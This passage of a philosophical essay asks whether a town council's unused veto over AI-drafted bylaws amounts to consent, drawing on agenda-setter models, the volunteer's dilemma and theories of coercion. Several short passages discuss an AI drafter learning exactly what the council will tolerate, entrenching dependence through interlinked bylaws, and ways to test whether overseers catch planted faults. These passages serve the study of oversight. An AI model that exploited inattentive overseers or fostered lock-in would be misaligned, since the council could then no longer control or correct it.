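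Whether silence counts as consent depends largely on whether people know about the scheme. Under the Dutch system, in force since 2020, adults who have not registered a choice receive a letter, then a second one if they don't reply, and are recorded as having no objection only if they don't respond to that either. Someone who reads both letters and does nothing is in much the same position as the members of Simmons's board. But someone who never opened the letters has not consented in this sense, and the register records both people in the same way. A country that relied on a single publicity campaign would have an even weaker claim to people's consent.

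One can defend opt-out donation without claiming that everyone on the register consented. The philosopher Michael Gill argues that taking organs from someone who didn't want to donate is no worse than failing to take them from someone who did, so a country should choose whichever rule makes fewer mistakes. On Johnson and Goldstein's figures, the opt-in rule would get the wishes of roughly 37 people in every hundred wrong, and the opt-out rule only about 3. Many people will think the two mistakes are not equally bad. Even if Gill is right, he has shown only that the rule is a good way to follow people's wishes, which doesn't support the clerk's claim that the council had agreed.

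### Subscriptions that renew by silence

Sellers have treated silence as consent for decades, and American regulators mostly allow it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, uses "negative option" to mean any sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining negative option billing* that the dispute has been over what sellers must disclose beforehand and how hard they may make it to cancel, not whether silence can count as acceptance.

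The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice asking for public comment, sets out the current law. The main statute for online sales, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires a seller to clearly disclose the material terms before taking the customer's billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Silence can therefore keep a subscription going, but only if the customer first agreed to the arrangement.

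In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much broader rule that would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC formally restored the older rule in February 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026), and the following month asked for comments on a replacement. It could now propose new text or take no further action, as Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) notes.

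The FTC still brings cases under the 2010 statute. In October 2026 it sued a contact lens retailer, alleging among other things that the company failed to explain properly how to cancel automatic refills (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*). New York City has gone further than the federal government with a rule, effective 1 October 2026, that requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

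The restored federal rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans like book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that 25 sellers fell under it. These clubs are the closest commercial equivalent of the town's arrangement. The rule gives members at least ten days to reject each selection, and a member who had less time can return the item for credit at the seller's expense. The town gives its council three times as long, but it sends the council more than one draft a day and has no equivalent of the right to return an item.

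## What an unused veto shows about its holder's wishes

Nobody disputes the clerk's second premise, that the council did not refuse. But the clerk also treats the lack of vetoes as evidence of what the council wanted, and it is weak evidence. Inertia is one reason, as the pension studies suggest, but other reasons apply even to a council that reads every page and acts promptly.

### Drafts that are only just good enough

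*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses what happens when one party writes a proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. The proposer might be a school superintendent whose budget goes to a referendum. If residents reject the budget, a fallback fixed by law applies. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the superintendent wants as large a budget as possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief in schooling, and ask how large a budget the residents will approve.

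An example with a single veto holder illustrates the main result. Suppose a noise bylaw can have any strictness between 0 and 100. The holder's ideal is 50 and the drafter's is 90. The holder prefers whichever of the draft and the fallback is closer to 50, and stays silent if they are equally close. The drafter knows all this.

Suppose the fallback, *f*, is below 50. A strictness of 100 − *f* is as far above 50 as *f* is below it, so the holder will let through anything from *f* to 100 − *f*. The drafter wants a strictness as close to 90 as possible, so it submits 100 − *f* or 90, whichever is lower.

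| Fallback | Drafts the holder lets through | Draft submitted | Distance from the holder's ideal | Distance from the drafter's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 | 0 |

The holder does not veto the draft in any of these cases, and would gain nothing by doing so. The unused veto shows only that the draft is no worse for the holder than the fallback. When the fallback is 45 or 20, the draft is exactly as far from the holder's ideal as the fallback is. When the fallback is 0, the draft is 10 points closer, but only because the drafter does not want to go beyond 90. If the drafter shared the holder's ideal, it would submit 50, and the holder would not veto that either.

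Someone who knows the fallback can infer more. If it is 45, silence guarantees a draft within 5 points of what the holder wants. This helps the clerk as long as the old bylaws work well. But if nobody updates an old bylaw for years and it slips from 45 to 20, silence becomes compatible with much worse drafts, even though the council is applying the same standard as before. (Whether a bad fallback also spoils consent is a separate question, which belongs with dependence.)

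Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge, if one is worth building, doesn't depend on how bad the old one was. But if the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a plan so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. These voters say yes in a ballot, so the problem also arises when approval is explicit. A recorded vote in the town would show that the council had decided something, but not that it liked the draft.

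By the same reasoning, expiry dates can give more power to whoever proposes the renewal. In the 1970s the US Congress considered a bill to eliminate unnecessary federal programmes by reviewing them from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because Congress would rather accept an inflated budget for an essential programme than see it get nothing. Jefferson's expiring laws have the same weakness if a single drafter writes all the renewals. The drafter could get almost anything passed, because the alternative would be no law at all.

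Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a way to test the model. Oregon let each school district raise a base amount without a vote, and this base grew by 6 percent a year from a figure tied to the district's spending in 1916. In many districts the base was zero, so voters had to choose between the board's budget and nothing. Under the model, these districts should spend more than districts with a generous base, other things equal. If voters got the budget that the middle voter wanted, the base would make no difference. The town could similarly check whether drafts depart further from the council's known views on subjects where the old bylaws are badly outdated.

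The model makes strong assumptions, and Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes, for example, that the drafter knows exactly what the holder will tolerate. The economist William Niskanen assumed much the same about government bureaus, which in his theory know precisely what legislators want while legislators know little about what services cost (Bendor and Moe 1985). A less knowledgeable drafter would sometimes go too far and provoke a veto. So a few vetoes a year might mean that a drafter is still learning the holder's limits, and none might mean that it has learned them. An AI system given five years of council minutes could plausibly predict those limits well. Even if it had no ambitions of its own, a town manager could instruct it to write the strictest bylaws that the council would accept.

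Another assumption is that the holder understands the draft. Lupia (1992) instead assumes that voters know more about the status quo than about a new proposal and are unsure what its author wants. This is closer to the town's situation, and it makes the council's silence even less informative, because silence then shows only that the council expected the draft to be no worse than the old bylaw.

The model also covers only one draft, while the town gets 400 a year. This makes little difference for a single holder whose wishes don't change, because once a bylaw of 55 is in force, the holder will block anything stricter and the drafter gains nothing by trying again. But a council that decides by majority can lose a great deal through a series of drafts that it never vetoes. Suppose three councillors each care only about their own ward's share of a budget of 100, and the drafter wants as much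 as possible for a central reserve.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C | Reserve | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
| After the first draft | 0 | 31 | 31 | 38 | B and C |
| After the second draft | 1 | 32 | 0 | 67 | A and B |
| After the third draft | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97 | A and C |

Two of the three councillors prefer each draft to what it replaces, so there is never a majority for a veto. At the end all three are far worse off than when they started. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that foresight doesn't protect voters from this in a wide class of cases, including the division of money. In the paper's model, a setter who can keep making proposals gets its favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was. The model's voters cannot make binding agreements with each other. Three real councillors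 might manage to stick together, but if they don't, we can't infer from the absence of vetoes whether they prefer the town's bylaws as a whole to the ones they started with.

### Two thousand drafts and no veto

So far we have assumed that the holder compares every draft with the fallback. The record is harder to interpret if the council may not be reading the drafts. Here a bad draft is one the council would strike out after a careful reading, and we assume it never strikes out a good one.

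If 2 percent of drafts are bad and the council catches half of the bad ones, the chance that any particular draft gets a veto is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. The chance that it gets through is 0.99, so the chance that all 2,000 get through is 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. The record rules out this combination almost completely. It could mean that far fewer than 2 percent of the drafts are bad, which the clerk may take as good news, or equally that the council catches far fewer than half of the bad ones.

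The record cannot distinguish these explanations, because the chance of a veto depends only on the share of bad drafts multiplied by the share of them that the council catches. Imagine two towns:

- In Ashford, one draft in 1,000 is bad, and the council catches half of the bad ones.
- In Brookfield, one draft in five is bad, and the council catches one bad draft in 400.

In each town the chance of a veto is 0.0005 per draft, so the chance of 2,000 drafts without a veto is about 37 percent. The expected number of bad bylaws in force is one in Ashford and 399 in Brookfield. Someone who initially thought the clerk's town was ten times more likely to resemble Ashford than Brookfield should still think so after seeing the record, with the odds unchanged.

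The record does limit the product of two numbers, the share of drafts that are bad and the share of bad drafts the council catches. This product is the chance of a veto per draft. If it were more than about 0.0015, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no vetoes. So if the council catches half of the bad drafts, probably no more than about six in 2,000 were bad. If 2 percent were bad, it probably catches fewer than one in thirteen. Another five years without a veto would halve the limit, but we still would not know whether the drafter writes few bad drafts or the council misses them.

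These figures treat each draft as a separate draw, which favors the clerk. In practice, a council may stop reading altogether. Suppose that 2 percent of drafts are bad and that the councillors had a one in twenty chance of giving up on reading them in the first month. The chance of an empty record then rises to about one in twenty, and anyone who sees an empty record should be almost certain that the councillors gave up.

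The town could estimate how often the council catches bad drafts by slipping in test drafts with known faults. If it planted 60 over a year and the council caught 30, the catch rate would be about half, and the absence of vetoes on real drafts would be good evidence that very few of them had been bad. If the council caught none of the 60, its catch rate would probably be below 5 percent, and the town could easily have 60 or more bad bylaws in force. The planted faults would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and someone would have to withdraw any uncaught test draft before its 30 days ran out. The tests would also measure the council's current attention, which may be better than in earlier years, particularly if the councillors know about the tests.

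Outside lawyers could instead read a random sample of the bylaws. If they read 200 and found no bad ones, the share of bad bylaws would probably be under 1.5 percent. This would reassure the residents, but it would help the clerk less than a good result on the test drafts, because finding the bylaws sound would not show whether the council had paid attention to them.

### Feared vetoes and dead ones

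A more flattering explanation for a drafter producing few bad drafts is that the veto makes it careful. Alexander Hamilton made this argument for the American president's veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788). Critics had called the power useless because presidents would rarely dare to use it. Hamilton agreed that presidents would more often be too timid than too rash. But he thought that legislators with bad intentions would often be restrained by "the bare apprehension of opposition", so the veto would work without anyone noticing.

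In the noise bylaw case, the drafter wants 90. With a fallback of 45, the drafter submits 55, so the veto moves the result by 35 points although the holder never uses it. With a fallback of 0, the veto has no effect, because the drafter gets 90 anyway. An outsider would see no veto on record in either case.

Political scientists have debated this problem in the case of the US Congress and the agencies it oversees. Congress seldom held hearings on what agencies did and often approved their budgets and appointments with little scrutiny, so many observers concluded that agencies did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that the same facts fit the theory that Congress controls the agencies. If agencies know that Congress keeps a "club behind the door", Congress will rarely need to use it, and the more effective the threat is, the less often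 Congress will have to carry it out.

Since the lack of hearings could not settle the matter, Weingast and Moran looked at whether an agency's behaviour changed with its overseers' wishes. They chose the FTC, which many people in the late 1970s considered the worst example of an agency out of control. They measured what members of its Senate oversight subcommittee wanted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. From 1964 to 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer protection laws, such as the Truth-in-Lending Act, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, and a smaller share under the older laws that consumer activists cared less about.

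After the 1976 election, the subcommittee lost almost all its members, and only two of the six who sat on it in 1977 had served there the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the subcommittee held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted some of the FTC's most controversial work. Weingast and Moran regard the clash as a new subcommittee reversing its predecessor's policies, which the FTC had been following faithfully. On their account, Congress intervened because the FTC had not yet adjusted to what its new overseers wanted.

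This is much better evidence than a count of hearings, but it is still only a correlation. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe found that several forces influenced votes at another agency, the National Labor Relations Board. He argued that models containing only Congress and an agency lose a lot of accuracy. In the FTC's case, the public's enthusiasm for consumer protection might have influenced the senators and the commissioners separately. An agency can also share its overseers' aims without having adopted them out of fear. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, includes forming goals independently in its definition of autonomy. An agency that did so would look obedient until its goals diverged from those of Congress.

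Later defenders of the theory sometimes overstate it. An article from the American Institute for Economic Research treats the fact that Congress need never use its weapon as evidence that the weapon is powerful, but a weapon that nobody fears also goes unused. Weingast and Moran were more careful. They said the lack of use was consistent with control, and looked for other evidence.

For a threat to work, the holder must also be able to find out what the drafter has done. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) make this a condition of controlling any expert to whom a legislature delegates work. If nobody on the council reads the drafts, the drafter can ignore the council's wishes without risk, and if only two members read them, it has reason to please those two. Similarly, Weingast and Moran found that congressional agencies served their oversight committees well, although those committees could be quite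 unrepresentative of Congress as a whole. They also reported that 193 statutes already gave Congress a veto over agency rules, and that the only systematic study of these vetoes had found that they mainly increased the power of committees.

Almost certainly nobody fears the British monarch's veto. A bill becomes an Act of Parliament only when the monarch assents to it. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who rejected a bill on the Scottish militia in 1708, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007). The legal right to refuse still exists, but UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes assent as a formality. According to Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021), this is because of a convention, based on long precedent and a sense of constitutional morality, under which monarchs have not blocked laws, should not and will not.

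The veto may have lost its force gradually. In 1788, 80 years after Anne's refusal, Hamilton still thought that a British king might use it in an extreme case. He added that a king who disliked a bill would use all his influence to stop it before it reached him, to avoid having to choose between accepting it and defying Parliament. So the king still had real power over legislation while the veto went unused, though much of this power probably came from royal patronage rather than fear of the veto.

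Nobody infers from three centuries of royal assent that each monarch liked each Act. The monarch gives assent expressly, so even an unbroken record of formal approval can be no evidence of what the person giving it wants. However, a disused veto is not quite the same as an abolished one. *Can the Government veto legislation by advising the Queen to withhold royal assent?* (2019) recounts that in January 2019, during the parliamentary struggle over Brexit, Sir Stephen Laws, formerly the government's chief legislative drafter, appeared to accept that ministers could stop a bill passed by both Houses by advising the Queen to refuse it. Such a veto would have belonged to the ministers, and the Queen's own wishes would still have been irrelevant.

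Queen's consent (now King's consent), a separate procedure, is harder to classify. Ministers must tell the Crown when a bill could affect its private interests, and the monarch can then object before Parliament approves the bill, according to Prospect. The Guardian's *Queen's secret influence on Scottish law revealed* (2022) reports that the Queen and Prince Charles vetted more than 1,000 laws this way during her reign. The newspaper had earlier reported that in the 1970s her lawyer persuaded the government to change a draft law so that it would not reveal her private wealth. Buckingham Palace denied that she had blocked any legislation, and The London Economic quoted it as saying that her role was purely formal and that consent was "always granted" when the government asked for it.

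The palace's statement and the newspaper's report could both be true. If officials changed the bills to meet the lawyer's objections, the Queen would have had no reason to withhold consent afterwards. To find out whether officials feared the veto, we would have to compare early versions of the bills with later ones and read the letters written in between.

The town could look for the same signs. It could check whether anyone changes a draft after a councillor complains about it, and whether the drafts changed after an election brought in members with different views. It could also run an experiment that Weingast and Moran could not run on the FTC. The town could ask the AI system for the same bylaw several times, telling it in half of the requests that the council strongly opposes high fines and may use its veto, and in the other half that the council no longer has a veto. If the fines were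 the same in both halves, the veto would probably have no effect on this drafter. If they were lower when the system was told about the possible veto, we would know that the drafter can respond to a veto, but not that it does so in its ordinary work, where its instructions may not mention the council.

Even when drafters fear a veto, an unused one is only indirect evidence of what its holder wants, because drafts depend on what the drafter expects the holder to block, and the drafter may be wrong. After five years without a veto to correct its expectations, a system could still be avoiding a subject that the council would have been happy for it to tackle.

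### When everyone waits for someone else

A council can also let through a draft that all its members want to stop. In Hume's example, none of the usurper's followers knew what the others wanted, but this can happen even when councillors do know. Suppose all nine dislike a draft and would vote against it if one of them read it closely, wrote out the objections and moved a motion. Each would still prefer a colleague to do that work.

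Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game with *n* players. If at least one player acts, everyone gains *b*, but each player who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The players choose without knowing what the others will do.

If the players have no way of deciding who should act, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. In that equilibrium, each player acts with some probability between zero and one. If everyone were certain to act, each player would do better by leaving it to the rest, and if no one were going to act, each would do better by acting. A player will randomize only if acting and waiting are equally good.

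Let *q* be the probability that any one player does nothing. A player who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who waits gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 players also wait, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so on average waiting brings *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). Setting the two equal gives

*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

Nobody acts if all *n* players wait, and the probability of this is

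*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

A single holder would act, since *b* is larger than *c*. The results below are for two or more holders, with *c* equal to one fifth of *b*.

| Holders | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 9 | 18% | 16% |
| 100 | 1.6% | about 20% |

Adding holders makes a veto less likely, even though all of them want it. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches *c*/*b*, here 20 percent. Having more colleagues to rely on doesn't benefit anyone, because each player's average result is still *b* − *c*, the same as from always doing the work. Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012) shows that larger groups remain more likely to do nothing even if only one of the volunteers has to do the work. Larger groups can do better if each extra volunteer reduces the others' work enough, as when several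 members split the reading.

Real groups are often better organised than this. *Let George Do It* points out that large groups that have overcome the problem aren't hard to find. The game has other equilibria, in which one player always acts and the rest always wait. Nine councillors who meet regularly could reach one of these by drawing up a rota. If the town made one named councillor responsible for objecting to each draft, nobody could hope that a colleague would do it.

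The dilemma also explains less of the town's record than one might expect. If all nine councillors had wanted to stop ten drafts, and the burden of objecting was always a fifth of the benefit, the chance of all ten getting through would be about one in 70 million. The council would have missed some but not all. Waiting for others to object can therefore explain an empty record only if there were hardly any such drafts, or if objecting was much more burdensome.

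Using the veto may well have been more trouble for its holder than putting up with the decision. Suppose any one of nine councillors can veto a draft on shop signs. The draft would cause each of them 1 unit of annoyance, while reading its 40 pages and arguing against it would take 2 units of effort. A veto would spare the nine of them 9 units in total, but no councillor gains by doing the work herself, even if she is certain that nobody else will. If most bad drafts are like this one, we should expect few or no vetoes. The residents' annoyance makes no difference unless the councillors take it into account.

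Making it easier to object would help. Hamilton thought that a president who was afraid to reject a law outright might still be willing to return it for reconsideration, and he expected this milder power to be more effective because presidents would use it more. The town could likewise let any member return a draft with a one-sentence objection. If that reduced the burden of objecting to a twentieth of the benefit, the chance that all nine would stay silent about a draft they disliked would fall from 16 percent to about 3 percent.

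## Dependence and the cost of refusing

A one-sentence objection takes little effort, but it leaves the council with the fallback. Suppose the town's old fire code relies on a state standard that the state has since repealed. If the council rejects the new draft, the town will have no enforceable fire code. The nine councillors let the draft through, and one of them later says that they had no choice. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that they merely acquiesced, because people with no tolerable alternative often give valid consent.

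### The passenger and the patient

Hume's passenger, who wakes up at sea, must obey the ship's master or drown. A patient with gangrene will die unless she lets a surgeon amputate her leg. Her options are no better than his, yet hardly anyone thinks her signature on the consent form is worthless. Guidance from the LSU Law Center comes close to that view, holding that informed consent means less as a treatment becomes more clearly necessary. But a patient may still refuse, so the surgeon's question is a real one even if almost every patient answers yes. In the United States, the constitutional right to privacy obliges the government to honour a refusal of care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

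In *Remarks on Coercion and Exploitation*, Wertheimer (1997) includes an amputation like this one among 23 cases of people agreeing to a proposal. In another case, a prestigious university offers a professor a large salary, less teaching and her own secretary. In a third, a shopkeeper agrees to pay a man an exorbitant price to collect her rubbish because he will otherwise break her windows. Wertheimer thinks all three people may have no rational choice except to accept, but that only the shopkeeper's agreement is clearly invalid. The man proposes to violate her rights if she refuses, while the surgeon and the university propose to leave things as they are.

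Wertheimer's central case of coercion is a threat to push a person below her "moralized baseline", which is what she is entitled to from the other party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists the legal philosopher Joseph Raz among others who use this kind of baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* explains Robert Nozick's example of why the choice of baseline matters. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to.

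The drawback is that we have to settle what people owe each other before we can identify coercion. Some philosophers therefore define coercion without moral terms, for example by how badly the alternatives would fail to meet a person's needs. But Kiener notes that they often admit such definitions cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. The patient's case shows why, since no alternative could be worse than hers.

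### What makes the difference

The fact that the surgeon did not cause the gangrene may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Klosko's example of a hospital that infects a man to get a promise out of him suggests that the cause matters. But a surgeon might carelessly knock a man down with her car and be the only person who can operate on him in time. If he agrees, the operation is not an assault, although she probably shouldn't charge for it. And if the passenger's friends had carried him aboard as a prank, without the master's knowledge, he still wouldn't consent to anything by failing to jump.

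Ferzan (2018), in *Consent and Coercion*, separates the question of whether a person's choice was so constrained that it was involuntary from the question of whether the person who obtained the consent applied wrongful pressure. Ferzan argues that a wrongful coercer may not rely on the consent even if the other person gave it freely enough. On this view, the hospital cannot enforce the promise, however free the infected man was.

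Another explanation is that the surgeon doesn't exploit the patient. In *Consent, Coercion, and Hard Choices*, Jeffrie Murphy (1992) admits that he once quoted Hume's ship as an obvious refutation of tacit consent, and that later work on coercion made him doubt that it was. He denies that a person's hard choices automatically create duties for others, but thinks everyone is obliged not to exploit people who face them.

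Exploitation seems to affect the terms of an agreement more than whether there was one. Wertheimer imagines a tug that finds a ship in distress and demands far more than the normal price for a tow. Accepting is reasonable and leaves the ship better off, so Wertheimer counts this as consensual exploitation. An English court faced a similar case in 1903, when a tug's master had demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug's master £200, but it would have been strange to say that the ship's captain had never agreed to the tow.

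It also matters that the surgeon asks the patient, while nobody asks the passenger anything. An innocent master might instead wake the passenger, explain the mistake, and ask him to promise to follow the ship's orders until the next port. If he said yes, he would seem as bound as the patient.

The council's position is harder to judge because it can answer the 30-day notice by doing nothing. When the fallback is intolerable, almost everyone will let the deadline pass, whether they are authorising the draft or have given up. The patient is under the same pressure, but her signature at least shows that she has authorised the operation. A bad fallback therefore weakens tacit consent more than express consent. This may be why Simmons's condition that objecting must not have extremely bad consequences seems right for a silent board but too strict for a patient who signs a form. If the town's old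 fire code has collapsed, the council should vote on the new one.

Finally, the patient agrees to much less than Hume's passenger supposedly does. She lets the surgeon remove her leg, while he supposedly accepts the master's "dominion". Urgent need gives a person good reason to agree to whatever meets the need, but it is a poor reason to infer that she agreed to anything else. The LSU Law Center points out that a patient who could not reasonably have refused all treatment may still say that she would have chosen a different one. Likewise, the council may have needed a fire code without wanting a clause that lets inspectors enter homes at night. Even if the councillors voted yes, the clerk could be much more confident that they agreed to a fire code than that they agreed to the clause.

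For difficult cases, Wertheimer suggests asking whether people would want, in advance, to be able to make such agreements and be held to them. A soldier would want to be able to surrender, because otherwise the enemy would have no reason to spare him. Hume explained his wounded man's debt to the surgeon in much the same way. According to the Pomona College handout, making people pay doctors encourages doctors to help, while making them keep promises to muggers would encourage muggings.

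A council would want to be able to accept a fire code in an emergency, but not under a rule that let the drafter attach anything to it, because that would reward drafters for letting the old bylaws decay. Asking what the council would want is a test of hypothetical consent, so it can only help decide when an actual yes should count.

Raz was concerned with the range of choices in a person's whole life, not only the validity of each agreement. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear, and a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so she can think only of survival. Raz holds that neither is autonomous, because autonomy requires both trivial and important options. A council could be in either position if it could refuse drafts on parking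 but nothing that mattered, or if every draft came with an emergency. Each of its decisions could be valid consent even though it had very little control over how the town was run.

### How the town came to depend on the system

Councils can come to depend on a drafter through bad luck. A flood might make the drainage rules useless, or the state might repeal the standard behind the fire code. If neither the drafting system nor its supplier caused the problem, the council is in much the same position as the patient. It can validly accept the new draft if somebody asks it for a decision, would honour a refusal, and doesn't use the emergency to add unrelated measures.

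A supplier can also create the dependence deliberately. It might store the bylaws in a format that no other software can edit, or insist on a contract that bars the town from hiring lawyers to draft them. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is preventing the other from doing better, as when someone offers a worker a badly paid job while stopping him from looking for another. If the supplier then offered to fix the fire code on condition that the council renewed its contract, Ferzan's argument suggests it could not rely on the council's agreement.

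An AI system could create the same dependence without anyone planning it. If each bylaw it drafts refers to a dozen earlier ones, striking one out might make the others unworkable. The supplier would not be to blame at first. But a supplier that discovered the problem and left it alone because it kept customers from leaving would seem as much to blame as one that had planned it.

Even deliberate lock-in would not necessarily make the fire code invalid. A surgeon may operate on a poisoning victim and charge a fee, because the surgeon did nothing wrong. Similarly, the town might be able to rely on the council's vote for the code, although the supplier could not rely on the vote to renew its contract.

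The remaining possibility is that the councillors made themselves dependent on the system. Suppose that they handed over the drafting in the first year, dismissed the town's two lawyers to save money, and stopped anyone from maintaining the old bylaws, and now cannot manage without the system. Someone who sells her boat and then needs the ferry still owes the fare, and it would be similarly odd for the councillors to complain that their dependence made their later decisions unfree.

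But she agrees to the fare when she buys a ticket, not when she sells the boat. Similarly, the councillors' earlier decision may deprive them of an excuse, but it is not consent to each later draft. A reckless climber who needs rescuing is to blame for his situation, but he hasn't agreed to whatever the rescuers may ask of him.

The earlier decision has even less force for people who had no part in it. A councillor elected in the fourth year inherits the town's legal obligations, including its contract with the supplier, but she did not bring the dependence on herself. For her, the dependence is more like the flood, except that the town caused it and now wants to rely on her silence. This weakens the clerk's case, though less than if the town had dismissed the lawyers to stop future councils from objecting. A resident who was ten years old at the time has even less to do with the decision.

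How much this matters depends largely on whether the newcomers can reverse the decision. If the town could hire new lawyers and repair the old bylaws in six months for $200,000, but the council spent the money on roads every year, the dependence would by now be partly the council's own choice. If the repairs would take ten years, no council could complete them in its four-year term, and each would inherit a dependence it could do little to change.

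### Preferences that adapt to what is available

So far the councillors have known what they wanted, even when they couldn't get it, but dependence can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. A person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without deciding to and usually without noticing.

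People can change their preferences in other ways that look like adaptation. A councillor who accepts that the lawyers are not coming back might deliberately teach herself to value the system's speed. Another might have worked with both the lawyers and the system and found the system better. Elster suggests we can recognise adaptation partly by whether it reverses. If the town rehired its lawyers, the councillor who had learned from experience would still prefer the system, while one whose preference had adapted would probably want the lawyers again.

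In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water but apparently felt no anger about it, since they knew no other way of living. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they protested to local officials and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that what people say they want is an unreliable measure of how well they are doing. She prefers to ask whether they have certain central capabilities, such as being able to enjoy good health and take part in politics.

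Nussbaum's standard helps in judging whether the town's bylaws serve its residents, but less in judging whether the council consented to them. A council could adapt to excellent bylaws as easily as to bad ones. Elster's account fits the clerk's problem better because it concerns how a preference arises, not whether its object is good.

An adapted preference does not by itself make consent invalid. A councillor who now likes the system, reads a draft and intentionally lets it pass has done everything Simmons requires. People's tastes always depend partly on what they have been able to get, and if this invalidated consent, very little consent would be valid. Adaptation is a stronger objection to the further claim that the council would choose this arrangement if it had others. If the supplier encouraged the council to lower its expectations so that the supplier could keep the contract, Ferzan's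 objection to wrongful coercers might also apply to the supplier, though manipulation is not the same as a threat.

### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

*Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982) studies the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area in central Appalachia. The land was rich in minerals, and a British-owned company had controlled most of it since the late nineteenth century. Gaventa asked why people living with such inequality so rarely challenged it. Many social scientists at the time would have taken the lack of open conflict to mean that people broadly agreed with how things were.

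Gaventa's answer builds on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that the powerful can win open disputes, keep complaints from reaching the people who decide, and influence what others want or think possible. Gaventa added that these effects build on each other over time. People who keep losing stop raising complaints, and eventually they may hardly see their situation as something to complain about. Miners in the area rebelled in the early 1930s and lost, and a long quiet followed.

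The town's record could have a similar history. Suppose four councillors moved to strike out a dozen drafts in the first year and lost every vote by five to four. If nobody has proposed a motion since, those defeats could explain the silence, even if the four now say the drafts are fine.

This kind of explanation is hard to disprove. If protest shows that people are unhappy and silence shows that someone has crushed them, nothing could show that they are content. Gaventa tried to avoid this problem by following the valley's history and looking at what people did when the company's control weakened. If people mount challenges once it becomes safer or more likely to succeed, their earlier silence was probably not agreement.

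Observers can also overlook resistance. Gaventa (2019) criticises commentators who used cultural stereotypes to explain support for Donald Trump in rural Appalachia, and argues that they missed widespread grassroots activism there. Someone who looked only at the council's vetoes could likewise miss resistance from councillors who never veto a draft but complain to the town manager every week, or quietly tell the police not to enforce a bylaw.

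Rousseau considered the same problem two centuries earlier. In *Legitimacy or domination?*, Saffon reads him as explaining how people can consent to their own domination, because those who depend on others come to accept the arrangements that keep them dependent. This would explain why he wanted no citizen to be rich enough to buy another, or poor enough to have to sell himself. On Saffon's reading, citizens must be economically independent to vote freely.

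### Does dependence make an authority seem legitimate?

Psychologists have tested part of this idea. According to system justification theory, people want to believe that their social order is fair, especially when they depend on it. Van der Toorn, in *the legitimation of inequality*, summarises five studies she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. Two surveyed people once and another followed the same people over time, in schools, politics and the law. People who depended more on an authority had more trust and confidence in it and were more willing to defer to it, even after allowing for how fairly it acted and how favourable its decisions were.

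The people in these surveys who depended on an authority may also have differed in some other way, so the researchers ran two experiments in which they made some participants more dependent on an authority than others. The more dependent participants considered the authority more legitimate and were more willing to comply with further requests. They also judged their outcomes to be more favourable, although both groups had received the same ones. If councillors behave like this, they may think better of a draft simply because they have nobody else to write it.

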